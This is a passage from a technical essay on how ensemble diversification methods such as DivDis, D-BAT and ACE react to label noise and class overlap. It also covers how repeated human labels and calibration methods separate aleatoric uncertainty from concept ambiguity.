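Experiments confirm that a mismatch does harm. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) joined pictures of digits to pictures of cars and trucks and varied how often the two cues agreed in the target data. D-BAT did best when the cues never agreed, and DivDis when they agreed half the time. At other rates of agreement, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Training more than two members didn't help. Daniels and colleagues found the same sensitivity across six datasets. They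 also found that ACE did poorly when its assumed lower bound was higher than the true mix rate. Neither study recorded whether the surplus disagreement occurred on mislabeled or overlapping inputs, so the claim that it would is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

### What the methods assume about source labels

ACE's formulation is the strictest, since it assumes that the labels match the intended concept perfectly. D-BAT's derivation assumes only that some classifier is the best possible on both the source and the target data. Symmetric noise doesn't violate that assumption, because the true rule still has the lowest expected error. Systematic errors can violate it, because the best classifier on the source data may reproduce the labeler's mistake and so not be the best on correctly labeled target data. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that D-BAT's second network will learn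 a second feature, but the proof covers a case where both features equal the label in every source example.

DivDis relies on the near-optimal set at a small tolerance, and label noise can leave that set empty. In practice, though, none of the three methods enforces a tolerance. Each minimizes the sum of the source loss and the target term, so the effect of noise depends on how it changes the balance between the two.

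With symmetric noise at rate η, a member that doesn't memorize can't get its source loss below the entropy *h*(η), which is 0.325 nats at η = 0.1 and 0.500 nats at η = 0.2. It can reach zero only by memorizing wrong labels. The floor itself does no harm, but noise also makes the source loss rise less when a member departs from the true rule.

### When noise makes disagreement cheaper

Take clear camels on sand, which occur in both the source and the target data. Member 1 gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, and member 2 gives it *q*. Let *a* be the strength of the disagreement term on these photos relative to the source loss. Under D-BAT, member 2 then minimizes

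−(1 − η) ln *q* − η ln(1 − *q*) − *a* ln [ *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* ].

The slope of this loss at *q* = ½ shows which side of one half the minimum is on. Member 2 switches to the wrong answer when

*a* > (1 − 2η) / (2*p* − 1).

The numerator is the penalty for a mistake, which label noise reduces. The denominator shrinks as member 1 becomes less certain, because contradicting an uncertain member gains less. If member 1 is calibrated to the noise, *p* is 1 − η and the two effects cancel, so the threshold stays at 1 whatever the noise rate. They don't cancel in ACE, because it trains on hard answers, which is equivalent to setting *p* = 1.

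| Noise rate η | D-BAT, calibrated first member | D-BAT, first member 98% confident | ACE, selected photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

So label noise allows the members some extra error, which they can use to disagree, but only if either an overconfident first member or hard training targets maintain the pressure to disagree. At η = 0.3, less than half the usual pressure is enough to make one member classify clear camels as cows.

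DivDis should react in nearly the opposite way. It computes mutual information from the heads' probabilities, and probabilities that allow for label noise look more independent than confident ones. If two identical heads both give the correct class a probability of 1 − η, their mutual information is

ln 2 − *h*(2η(1 − η)),

which is 0.693 nats with clean labels, 0.222 at η = 0.1 and only 0.013 at η = 0.3. At that noise rate, the term has almost nothing left to gain from separating the heads, even though they are exact copies. DivDis could then miss a real ambiguity rather than invent one. A larger weight on the term might compensate, and heads that memorize the wrong labels would stay confident and keep the pressure up.

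This follows from the published formulas, but nobody seems to have checked it on trained networks. The model is also very simple, since it assumes a member can change its answer on one kind of photo without changing its answers on any other kind.

On a toy problem with clean labels, Lee and colleagues found that two heads fit the source data with nearly the same rule for about 100 training steps before diverging. Early stopping, the standard remedy for memorizing noisy labels, might therefore end training before the heads have separated. It is an open question whether heads trained on noisy data separate before they memorize the wrong labels.

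### Dark photos among the most disputed

ACE makes the heads' existing disagreement more confident. This works well if they already differ a little on cows on sand. But suppose both heads begin with the background rule and give a cow on sand a 10 percent chance of being a "cow". The photo's selection score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A photo too dark to make out, with both heads at 50 percent, scores 0.25, and a clear camel on which both heads are 98 percent sure scores 0.02.

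The dark photos therefore come first, and the 60 in the earlier example are enough to fill all 20 places that a correct lower bound would provide. A photo resembling a mislabeled camel would rank even higher, at about 0.90, if only one head had memorized the label. It may be uncommon for only one head to do so in ACE, because its heads share a network and train on the same labels.

Once ACE selects a photo, training the heads to disagree on it can raise its epistemic score. Photo B, the dark photo, had a score of 0.005 because every member was unsure. If ACE trains one head to answer "cow" and the other "camel", and this training has the same weight as source labels that are 55 percent "cow", the heads move to probabilities of 0.775 and 0.275 and the score rises to 0.13. If the source data contains no dark photos, no labels counteract this training. The heads can then become as confident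 as they are on photo A, in which case the epistemic score no longer distinguishes the two photos.

Daniels and colleagues offer a partial defense. Training on hard answers pushes each head's decision boundary away from the selected photos and toward regions with few photos. If the boundaries of human concepts also lie in sparse regions, as they assume, this training should favor natural concepts over arbitrary mixtures of them. DivDis doesn't push boundaries this way, and in their tests on realistic data, its heads matched the intended pair of concepts less well than theirs did.

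The defense should work best when overlap is gradual. If photos range continuously from clear cows through blurry animals to clear camels, any boundary through the blurry ones separates photos that are nearly alike, and ACE discourages that. It should help much less if the dark photos form a separate clump. One head can put the whole clump on the "cow" side and the other on the "camel" side. Both boundaries then run through sparse regions, but the heads still disagree about every dark photo. A preference for sparse regions can't distinguish a clump of cows on sand from a clump of animals too dark to make out. Source labels protect better here, but only if some of the labeled photos are dark.

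The same clump could distort ACE's estimate of the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the assumed lower bound until the validation loss gets clearly worse. If the heads can disagree about dark photos without adding much to the loss, the loss stays low for longer and the estimated mix rate is too high. They don't test this case, but they warn that their method can produce disagreement based on unrelated features, and that generally harder inputs may cause disagreement where the concepts agree. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a similar failure in D-BAT, where it may be easier for the second network to tell target inputs from source inputs than to learn a new feature. In the camel example, its rule could be "use the background, but reverse the answer if the photo is dark".

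*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) describes an older method, Co-teaching+, which keeps only the examples on which its two networks disagree, then guards against wrong labels by applying Co-teaching's low-loss selection to them. ACE can't apply this filter to the target photos it selects, because they have no recorded labels from which to calculate a loss. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) builds on D-BAT but doesn't need the separate unlabeled dataset. If a method of this kind makes ensemble members disagree on labeled examples instead, it could use a low-loss filter, but it may also pick mislabeled examples for them to disagree on.

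### Choosing a member with 16 labels

Noise also affects the last step of DivDis, in which a person's 16 labels decide which head to keep. Suppose one head uses the animal and the other the background, and they disagree on all 16 photos. The animal head is right on the truly ambiguous photos, but suppose each head is equally likely to match the person's label on photos where the disagreement comes from noise or overlap.

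If each of the 16 photos has a one in four chance of being truly ambiguous, the animal head is expected to be right on 62.5 percent of them (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). Exactly one head is right on each photo, so the animal head needs at least 9 of the 16 to win.

| Chance that a flagged photo is truly ambiguous | Expected accuracy of the animal head | It wins | Tie | It loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
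| 10% | 55% | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 2% | 1% |

In the bottom row, half of the labels are useless and the choice is still almost always right, which is a strength of the method. At 25 percent, it's right about five times in six if ties are broken by a coin flip, which may or may not be good enough. In the top row, the choice is random, but you can't tell that from the result, because one head usually wins and a score like 10 to 6 is unremarkable by chance.

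Lee and colleagues prove how many randomly drawn labels are enough to find the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ,

*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and a 95 percent chance of success, the formula gives 9 labels if every flagged photo is truly ambiguous, so that Δ = 1. If only a quarter are, Δ falls to 0.25 and the formula gives 141. It is a cautious bound, and about 40 labels would actually do, but noise in the flagged set still makes the choice several times more expensive.

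Assuming coin flips is also fairly optimistic, since they favor neither head. If 12 of the 16 photos resemble mislabeled camels, and the animal head memorized the wrong labels, the background head wins 12 to 4. More labels of the same kind would make that wrong choice more certain.

Another of their suggestions, which needs no target labels, is to use Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. In a test on pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, and a single source image was enough to see this. Two heads that differed only because of noise would probably highlight much the same regions. However, a person has to know what to look for, and the highlighting doesn't always show how the network uses a region.

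### Natural exceptions in Waterbirds

The closest thing to a test with imperfect labels on real images uses Waterbirds without removing the photos whose background doesn't match the bird. These make up 240 of the 4,795 photos in the source data (5 percent). All the labels name the bird, so those 240 labels are wrong for a head that is supposed to learn the background.

Daniels and colleagues trained two heads on these photos in two ways. Either both heads learned from the bird labels, or one learned from them and the other from separate background labels. The table gives accuracy in percent. ACE appears twice, once with an assumed lower bound of 0.5 on the mix rate and once with 0.1. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the bird head had the lowest accuracy.

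| Method | Bird: shared labels | Bird: own labels | Background: shared labels | Background: own labels | Worst group: shared labels | Worst group: own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 94.8 | 70.9 | 75.6 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 53.9 | 54.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 91.7 | 72.9 | 92.4 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 89.6 | 68.7 | 91.8 | 33.1 | 50.3 |
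| Ordinary training | 84.7 | – | 63.1 | – | 51.1 | – |

D-BAT's results changed the most. With shared labels, its bird accuracy was 60.2 percent, with a spread of 19.4 points between runs. When each head had the labels for its own concept, accuracy rose to 89.6 percent and the spread fell to 0.8 points. Daniels and colleagues think this is probably because the first head learns a cleaner version of the background rule, which gives the second head a better rule to disagree with. This fits D-BAT's training order, in which any confusion in the first network passes to the second.

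Removing noise does not explain the whole improvement, because background labels also supply the rival concept, which is most of what the method was supposed to discover. Tuning matters too. Pagliardini and colleagues got 88.7 percent on Waterbirds from the bird labels alone, and Daniels and colleagues note that the original D-BAT experiments weighted the disagreement term at between 0.0001 and 0.01. Daniels and colleagues list a weight of 0.15 for D-BAT on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, and they report reusing their earlier settings here. DivDis also did better in its own paper, where its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.0 to 85.6 percent, depending on how Lee and colleagues tuned it. The 60.2 percent may therefore reflect too much weight on disagreement as well as the 5 percent of contrary labels.

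For DivDis and ACE, the exceptions mainly reduced the accuracy of the background head. With shared labels, DivDis recovered the background with 72.9 percent accuracy, almost 20 points lower than with background labels, while its bird accuracy barely changed. ACE with a bound of 0.5 was the only method that recovered both concepts well from the bird labels alone. That bound suited the test because the concepts differ on about half of the target photos. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's background accuracy was close to that of DivDis.

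It isn't clear that a detector should recover the background here. The 240 exceptions are strong evidence that the labels refer to the bird, so a 2 percent tolerance would exclude the background rule. ACE still found that rule, which is useful to someone who suspects the exceptions are labeling errors but a false alarm to someone who trusts them.

The test also differs from ordinary label noise because, for the background head, the errors occur only on the exceptions, whereas random mistakes would occur mostly on ordinary photos. Finally, Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which head stood for which concept, so the accuracies don't account for any mistakes in choosing a head.

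### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that flips a known share of source labels, trains DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on them, and measures where the members then disagree. The closest is a toy test by Lee and colleagues, in which the inputs were points on a plane and either coordinate could separate the two source classes. They added noise to the horizontal coordinate, which the intended rule uses, so that this rule made some errors while the rule using the vertical coordinate made none. DivDis still found both rules. This suggests that DivDis can recover the intended concept even when that concept doesn't fit the source data perfectly, at least with two simple features. But the noise was in the inputs rather than the labels, and the data did contain two rival concepts, so the test couldn't produce a false alarm about concept ambiguity.

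*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trains ensembles on labels that annotators dispute, using a diversity term that either preserves or suppresses disagreement among the members. Which setting worked better depended on the structure of the annotators' disagreement. If that holds more widely, how strongly to push classifiers to disagree depends on why the labels conflict, which someone using DivDis, D-BAT or ACE usually doesn't know in advance.

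## Separating the causes by collecting more labels

The most direct way to find out why labels conflict is to ask people for more labels. Suppose the ten-member ensemble splits five to five on each of photos A, B and C. Three people label these photos and relabel the source photos most similar to each one, without seeing the recorded labels or each other's answers.

| Photo | New labels for the photo | New labels for similar source photos | Likely cause |
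|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cow on sand | All "cow" | Same as the recorded labels | Rival concepts |
| B, too dark to make out | Usually split | Split, if the source data has dark photos | Class overlap |
| C, a camel much like the mislabeled one | All "camel" | One changes from "cow" to "camel" | A wrong source label |

The answers for photo A show that "cow" means the animal, which settles the choice between the two concepts. People agree on both photo A and photo C, so their answers alone don't distinguish the two cases. The relabeled source photos do, because they reveal the training error behind photo C. If the developer corrects that label and retrains the ensemble, the disagreement on photo C should disappear, while the disagreement on photo A remains.

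Three labels can also mislead. If each person calls photo B a cow with probability 0.55, all three give the same answer about a quarter of the time.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same people to label the same items again, after long enough for them to forget their first answers, helps separate slips and guesses from differences in what people mean by the category.

Suppose two annotators sort photos into two classes and differ on 20 percent of them. If slips are the only cause and each person errs at rate *e*, then 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.2, so *e* is about 11 percent. The same formula applies to two answers from one person, so an annotator who labels the photos again would contradict their own earlier label on 20 percent of them. If the annotators instead apply different rules and never slip, they never contradict themselves.

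Most pairs of annotators probably do some of each. Let *b* be how often the two people differ, *w* how often each contradicts themselves, and *r* the share of photos on which their rules differ. Where the rules agree, the two people differ at rate *w*. Where the rules conflict, they differ unless exactly one of them slips, which gives a rate of 1 − *w*. Therefore

*b* = (1 − *r*)*w* + *r*(1 − *w*), and so *r* = (*b* − *w*) / (1 − 2*w*).

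The table applies this to two annotators who differ on 20 percent of photos.

| Each contradicts their own earlier label on | Slip rate | Share of photos on which their rules differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 11.3% | 0% |

Repeat labeling can't separate slips from class overlap, because someone who guesses afresh at a dark photo each time contradicts themselves as often as they contradict others, just as someone who slips does. Collecting five labels per photo helps, because slips mostly produce a single dissenter while guessing mostly produces close votes. Suppose two people differ on 20 percent of photos. If this is because everyone slips on 11.3 percent of photos, 35 percent of photos get a four-to-one vote and 10 percent get a three-to-two vote. If it is because 40 percent of photos are pure coin flips and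 people label the rest perfectly, 12.5 percent get a four-to-one vote and 25 percent get a three-to-two vote.

The test also depends on how annotators behave. Annotators who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are, and one who always writes "cow" when a picture is too dark to make out appears to be following a rule.

### The cost of many labels per photo

If people are equally likely to give a photo either of two labels, five labels will all agree 6.25 percent of the time, so a few dark photos will still be mistaken for clear ones. Measuring how divided people are takes more labels. With *n* independent labels, the standard error of the share who answer "cow" is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the probability of that answer. For *p* = 0.5, a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 labels and one of 0.05 takes 100. At 25 labels each, 1,000 target photos would need 25,000 labels.

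Pooling labels from similar photos requires fewer new labels than labeling each photo many times. *JUCAL* notes that datasets rarely contain exactly the same input twice, and that typical models infer randomness when nearly identical inputs have different labels. Pooling works if the true label probabilities change little between similar inputs, but a classifier may treat two photos as similar when people can easily tell them apart.

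*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model gives a large group of scans a probability of 50 percent. Every scan in the group might be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. With one label per scan, the labels are half "yes" and half "no" either way. A second independent label per scan distinguishes the two cases, because doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones.

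The same idea works as a measurement. Let *p* be the true probability that a person answers "cow" for a photo, and *m* the average of *p* over a group of photos that the classifier can't tell apart. Then

*m*(1 − *m*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*).

The first term on the right is the randomness in people's answers to a single photo, and the second is the variation between photos that the classifier groups together. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives the example of the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. The second term is 0 for a set of such drawings that divide people evenly, and 1/4 for an equal mix of clear vases and clear faces.

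Two people disagree about a photo with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half of the disagreement rate estimates the first term. Suppose 200 photos have an average *p* of 0.5 and two labels each, and the labels differ on 15 percent of them. Randomness in people's answers then accounts for 0.075 of the total of 0.25, or 30 percent, and the other 70 percent comes from the classifier's failure to separate the photos. This estimate takes 400 labels, which would cover only 16 photos at 25 labels each.

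### Predicting two answers at once

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) builds this measurement into training. The network predicts two people's answers to the same input jointly, and training minimizes −ln *p*(*y*₁, *y*₂ | *x*). The title refers to copying a neighbor's answer, which helps a student who doesn't know the answer but not an expert. So the researchers measure how much the network's prediction of the second answer changes when it is given the first.

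For an answer *y*, their estimate of epistemic variance is

*V* = *p*(*y* | *x*) · [ *p*(*y* | *y*, *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*) ],

where *p*(*y* | *y*, *x*) is the probability of *y* as the second answer when the first was also *y*. Suppose the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.5. If it has lumped together dark photos that all divide people evenly, the first answer provides no information about the second, so the probability stays at 0.5 and *V* is 0. If it has lumped together clear cows and clear camels, a first answer of "cow" raises the probability to 1, and *V* is 0.25.

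Johnson and colleagues prove that calibrated predictions of pairs are equivalent to *second-order calibration*. For inputs that the network can't tell apart, the reported probability is then the average of the true ones, and *V* is their variance. For any β between 0 and 1, the reported probability is therefore within √(*V*/β) of the true one for at least a fraction 1 − β of inputs. If *V* is 0.0005 and β is 0.05, at least 95 percent of inputs have a true probability within 0.1 of the reported one.

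The proof makes no assumption about how labels depend on inputs, an advantage over Bayesian methods and ensembles. It does assume that the two answers are independent given the input and that the network is calibrated on pairs. Training encourages this calibration but doesn't guarantee it. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues also show how to widen the intervals for a miscalibrated network, using held-out inputs with two labels each (a million in their illustration).

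They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, whose photos have about 51 human labels each, and on a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the middle of each image. The table compares each method's reported variance with its squared error against the human label shares, summed over classes.

| Method | Reported, ordinary photos | Actual, ordinary photos | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
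|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, same kind of network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network with a Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the variance among its members stayed the same, probably because all eight networks missed the same patterns. Pair prediction tracked the change well. However, training each time drew a new random pair from each photo's 50 or more labels, so the experiment doesn't show that two labels per photo are enough. The networks sometimes overfit and produced negative variances, a problem that an extra penalty reduced. The test photos were of the same kind as the training photos, so the results don't cover new combinations, such as a cow on sand.

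The method also works when a question has several right answers. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on requests about the digits of π, giving it two randomly chosen true statements for each request. They then divided an answer's probability by its probability after the model had received that same answer as a first response, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.25. They prove that, for a calibrated model, the share of answers no expert would give is at most one minus the average ratio. The measured share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. However, the ratio was about 10,000 for some malformed answers, although it should never exceed 1.

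### Calibrating with more than two labels

Two labels per photo reveal the variance of the true probabilities in a group, but not their whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to *k* labels. They study predictors that output a *mixture*, which is a set of possible label probabilities, each with a weight. An ensemble is one example, because its members' predictions form a mixture. A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if its mixture matches the distribution of true label probabilities among the inputs that receive the same prediction.

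This property makes the entropy decomposition accurate on average. The average entropy of the predictions equals the average entropy of people's answers across the group, and the epistemic score measures how far the photos' true probabilities are from the group's average. Neither is guaranteed for ordinary ensembles.

The simplest way to achieve it has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and group inputs by its predictions.
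2. Collect *k* independent labels for each of many held-out inputs.
3. For a new input, output the collection of label shares found in its group.

If each photo gets five labels, a group of dark photos on which labelers are evenly divided will mostly have "cow" shares of 0.4 and 0.6, while a group that mixes clear cows with clear camels will have shares of 0 and 1.

With few labels, however, chance alone makes the shares vary. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests models against known label probabilities, gives an example in which every input has a true probability of one half and receives two labels. The share is then 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, although the true probability is the same for every input. On the benchmark's credit-risk task, the calibrated predictor had an error of only 0.017 against the distribution of label pairs, but 0.144 against the true mixture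 of probabilities.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that using *k* labels adds an error of at most the number of classes divided by 2√*k*. For two classes and 25 labels, the bound is an average error of 0.1 in the probability of "cow", the same as the standard error calculated earlier. Two labels are enough if you measure uncertainty by 4*p*(1 − *p*) instead of entropy, because the rate at which the two labels disagree estimates it directly. To get within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, their theorem requires about 74,000 pairs of labels per group. This is extremely cautious, since treating the disagreement rate as an ordinary percentage gives about 400 pairs.

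On CIFAR-10H, they sorted photos into 100 groups by the predicted class and its probability, and used half of the photos for calibration. The error in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell from 0.307 with two labels per photo to 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with 50. An ensemble of eight networks did about as well as two labels per photo, with an error of 0.308. The improvement with more labels is clear, but the absolute sizes of the errors are hard to interpret. The paper gives the photos' average true entropy as 0.17, so estimating zero for every photo would seem to beat both the ensemble and the two-label method. The paper probably averages the errors and the entropy differently.

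The guarantee applies to groups of photos that get the same prediction, not to single photos. If the classifier gives a cow on sand the same prediction as a set of dark photos, the estimate describes that whole group. The guarantee also applies only to data like the calibration photos. The source data may contain no cows on sand, so someone looking for concept ambiguity needs repeated labels for target photos. Even then, the uncertainty about photos A and C counts as lack of knowledge in both cases, since people agree about each photo.

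### Training an output on human disagreement

Another option is to collect repeated labels once and train a classifier to predict where people will disagree. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) tests this on restaurant reviews. The system predicts what a review conveys about the food, service, ambiance and noise, then uses these attributes to predict the review's overall sentiment. Five heads on a frozen language model predict the attributes, and the variance among their predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, the *aleatoric head*, learns from annotators' answers which reviews people find unclear.

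The researchers compared several ways to train this output by how well its estimates correlated with the annotators' answers.

| Training for the aleatoric estimate | Rank correlation with annotators |
|---|---|
| No dedicated output | 0.356 |
| Entropy of the predictions, without annotator labels | 0.412 |
| Size of the prediction errors, without annotator labels | 0.523 |
| Annotators' answers | 0.785 |

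A conventional ensemble of five complete models also reached only 0.356. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement alone can't recover human disagreement, so a model has to learn it from people. The epistemic estimate's correlation with prediction errors barely changed across the four versions, which suggests that the extra output doesn't interfere with the estimate.

The 0.785 exaggerates the advantage, though. Only the aleatoric head trained on the quantity that the test measured. That quantity was also the share of annotators who answered "unknown", which isn't quite disagreement. One review that the head scored as highly unclear reads only "Disappointing." Every annotator might agree that the reviewer's opinion of the noise level is unknown. The advantage persisted on datasets about emotions and hate speech but was much smaller in absolute terms, with best correlations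 of 0.198 and 0.463, compared with 0.118 and 0.271 for the conventional ensemble.

An ambiguity detector could use a head like this to remove many photos like B without anyone labeling them. The head would need dark photos to learn from, and it could be as wrong as any other classifier on unfamiliar target data.

### What repeated labels still hide

Collecting more labels doesn't remove mistakes that annotators share. If 90 percent of annotators mistake a camel lying down for a cow, pair prediction and higher-order calibration would both treat 0.9 as the true probability of "cow", because both define the true probability of a label as the share of annotators who would choose it.

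Annotators' shared habits also reduce how much each new label adds. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models similar experts as if the same random noise could drive their answers, so a second opinion from a similar expert may add little. If any two people's answers to a photo have a correlation of 0.2, 25 labels give only about as much information as four independent ones, and collecting more can never raise that above five.

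The labels also have to come from people who have only the information the classifier gets. The ranger beside the camera knows which animal is in each dark photo, so two labels from the ranger always agree. Pair prediction would then count the class overlap as lack of knowledge. Johnson and colleagues used this effect deliberately in a simulation where experts cross a frozen lake and always avoid an unsafe patch. The patch is visible to the network only half of the time. When it was hidden, their method rejected routes across the lake, because two expert routes shared information that the network lacked. Some labels can't be repeated at all. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which happen only once per patient.

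A category with no settled meaning is harder to detect, because a photo of a mixed herd can split the labels the same way a dark photo does. Both methods count the disagreement over the herd as aleatoric, although the developer could remove it by defining the category. Most of the photos that Ahdritz and colleagues' model rated most aleatoric were of poor quality, but one clearly showed a cat in a person's arms. Annotators had also disagreed about that photo, and the label counts don't show why.

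Asking people for their reasons is the most direct way to tell a dark photo from a mixed herd, because "I can't make it out" and "there are more camels" call for different responses. Offering an "unknown" option, as in the restaurant data, takes less effort. People can choose it for a dark photo, but someone who labels a mixed herd by its most common animal has no reason to.

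## Separating the causes from model predictions alone

Collecting more labels is slow, and for some data it is impossible. But rival concepts, label noise and class overlap also leave different patterns in the classifiers' predictions. You can look for these patterns without new labels in four ways: by comparing disagreement on source and target data, checking whether the same members keep agreeing with each other, retraining the ensemble under changed conditions, and measuring how similar each photo is to the network's training data. Researchers have tried parts of all four, mostly for other purposes.

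### Comparing source and target disagreement

This test measures how often two members disagree on held-out source photos and, separately, on target photos. The source photos must be held out because members that fit every label agree on the training photos they share.

If rival concepts are fully correlated on the source data, they don't add to the ensemble's disagreement rate there, but class overlap and label errors copied by the models do. That rate therefore estimates the disagreement caused by label noise and class overlap.

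Suppose noise and overlap are equally common in both datasets, and ten members divide five to five wherever the rival concepts differ. Two members then disagree on 5/9 of those photos. If *s* is the source rate, *t* the target rate and *r* the share of target photos on which the concepts differ,

*t* = (1 − *r*)*s* + (5/9)*r*.

A rise from 0.5 to 11 percent gives an *r* of about 19 percent, while a rise from 8 to 11 percent gives only 6 percent. The smaller rise could also be chance, because its standard error is about 4 percentage points with one pair of members and 100 photos from each dataset.

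The closest published use is the Detectron, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022). It trains extra classifiers to match an existing one on the source data but disagree with it on a small set of target inputs. As a control, it trains others to disagree with the existing classifier on unseen source inputs. If disagreement is easier to achieve on the target inputs, the data have shifted.

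Ginsberg and colleagues also tried the simpler comparison with an ordinary ensemble. The table shows how often each approach detected a real shift using 50 target inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Target data | Ordinary ensemble | Classifiers trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| New photos collected to resemble CIFAR-10 | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 13% | 96% |
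| Heart patients from other health systems | 32% | 82% |

An ordinary ensemble can evidently miss a shift that matters, so steady disagreement is only weak evidence that no such shift has occurred. We also can't identify the cause of a rise in disagreement from the rise alone. Ginsberg and colleagues study shifts in which the inputs change but the relationship between input and label stays the same, and they did not introduce a rival concept. Using the comparison to diagnose concept ambiguity is still a proposal.

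Their control would also work for DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, which raise target disagreement by design. A fair baseline for them is a second ensemble trained to disagree on held-out source photos. Training has to stop early enough, though, because Ginsberg and colleagues found that their classifiers eventually disagreed with the original classifier on nearly every example in both datasets.

The comparison fails when the correlation is incomplete. If 5 percent of the source photos break the link between animal and background, as in Waterbirds, an evenly divided ensemble disagrees on 2.8 percent of source photos because of the rival concepts alone. If 5 percent of the target photos also break the link, the disagreement rate doesn't rise from source to target.

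It fails in the opposite direction when target photos are harder to make out. If no source photo is dark but 19 percent of the target photos are, and the members split evenly on those, disagreement rises from 0.5 to 11 percent without any rival concept. A partial remedy is to compare only photos on which the individual members are equally unsure, as Abe and colleagues did. Photo A, the cow on sand, would still stand out because the members are as confident about it as about clear source photos, but Photo B, which is too dark to make out, would not. The remedy fails if the members are confident about dark photos too.

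### Checking whether the same members side together

If two rival concepts cause the splits, the members that learned the animal vote together across the disputed photos, and so do the members that learned the background. If the splits come from unrelated memorized errors, or from tiny differences on dark photos, which members vote together should change from photo to photo.

Members also agree by chance. In a five-to-five split, each member has four of the other nine on its side, so if the splits are independent, any two members agree on 4/9 of the disputed photos, or 44 percent. Two permanent blocs give the same average, because 20 of the 45 pairs always agree and the other 25 never do. The average can't distinguish these cases, so you have to look at how agreement varies between pairs. The last row of the table uses the earlier example of 200 disputed photos, 20 of them like photo A, and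 assumes that the other 180 split independently.

| Cause of the splits | Agreement within a bloc | Agreement across blocs | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Two rival concepts | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| Rival concepts on 20 of 200 photos | 50% | 40% | 44% |

Counting identical splits can reveal the blocs more directly. Ten members can divide five to five in 126 ways, so a particular division should occur once or twice among 200 independent splits. If the 20 photos like A all share one division, only about 1.4 of the other 180 will match it by chance. A person who labels 16 of the photos with that division will see about 15 like A, compared with fewer than two when choosing from all 200. Real members will be less consistent. If each one departs from its rule on 10 percent of photos, only about seven of the 20 will show the exact division, still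 well above the one or two expected by chance.

For images that resemble the training data, independence between a network's errors on different images is a realistic baseline. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2 percent of the networks and another by 60.7 percent. If the errors were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would be expected to classify both correctly, and 21.83 percent did. Among roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percent.

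The baseline is less reliable on unfamiliar images. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photos but 0.257 on sketches. Some networks were therefore better at sketches in general, so their errors were correlated even though nobody had planted a rival concept. Jordan doesn't know why accuracy varied more on sketches.

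The best evidence that rival rules produce blocs comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training labels perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On 1,000 strings where the rules conflict, such as ")(", most networks fell into two clusters, one for each rule.

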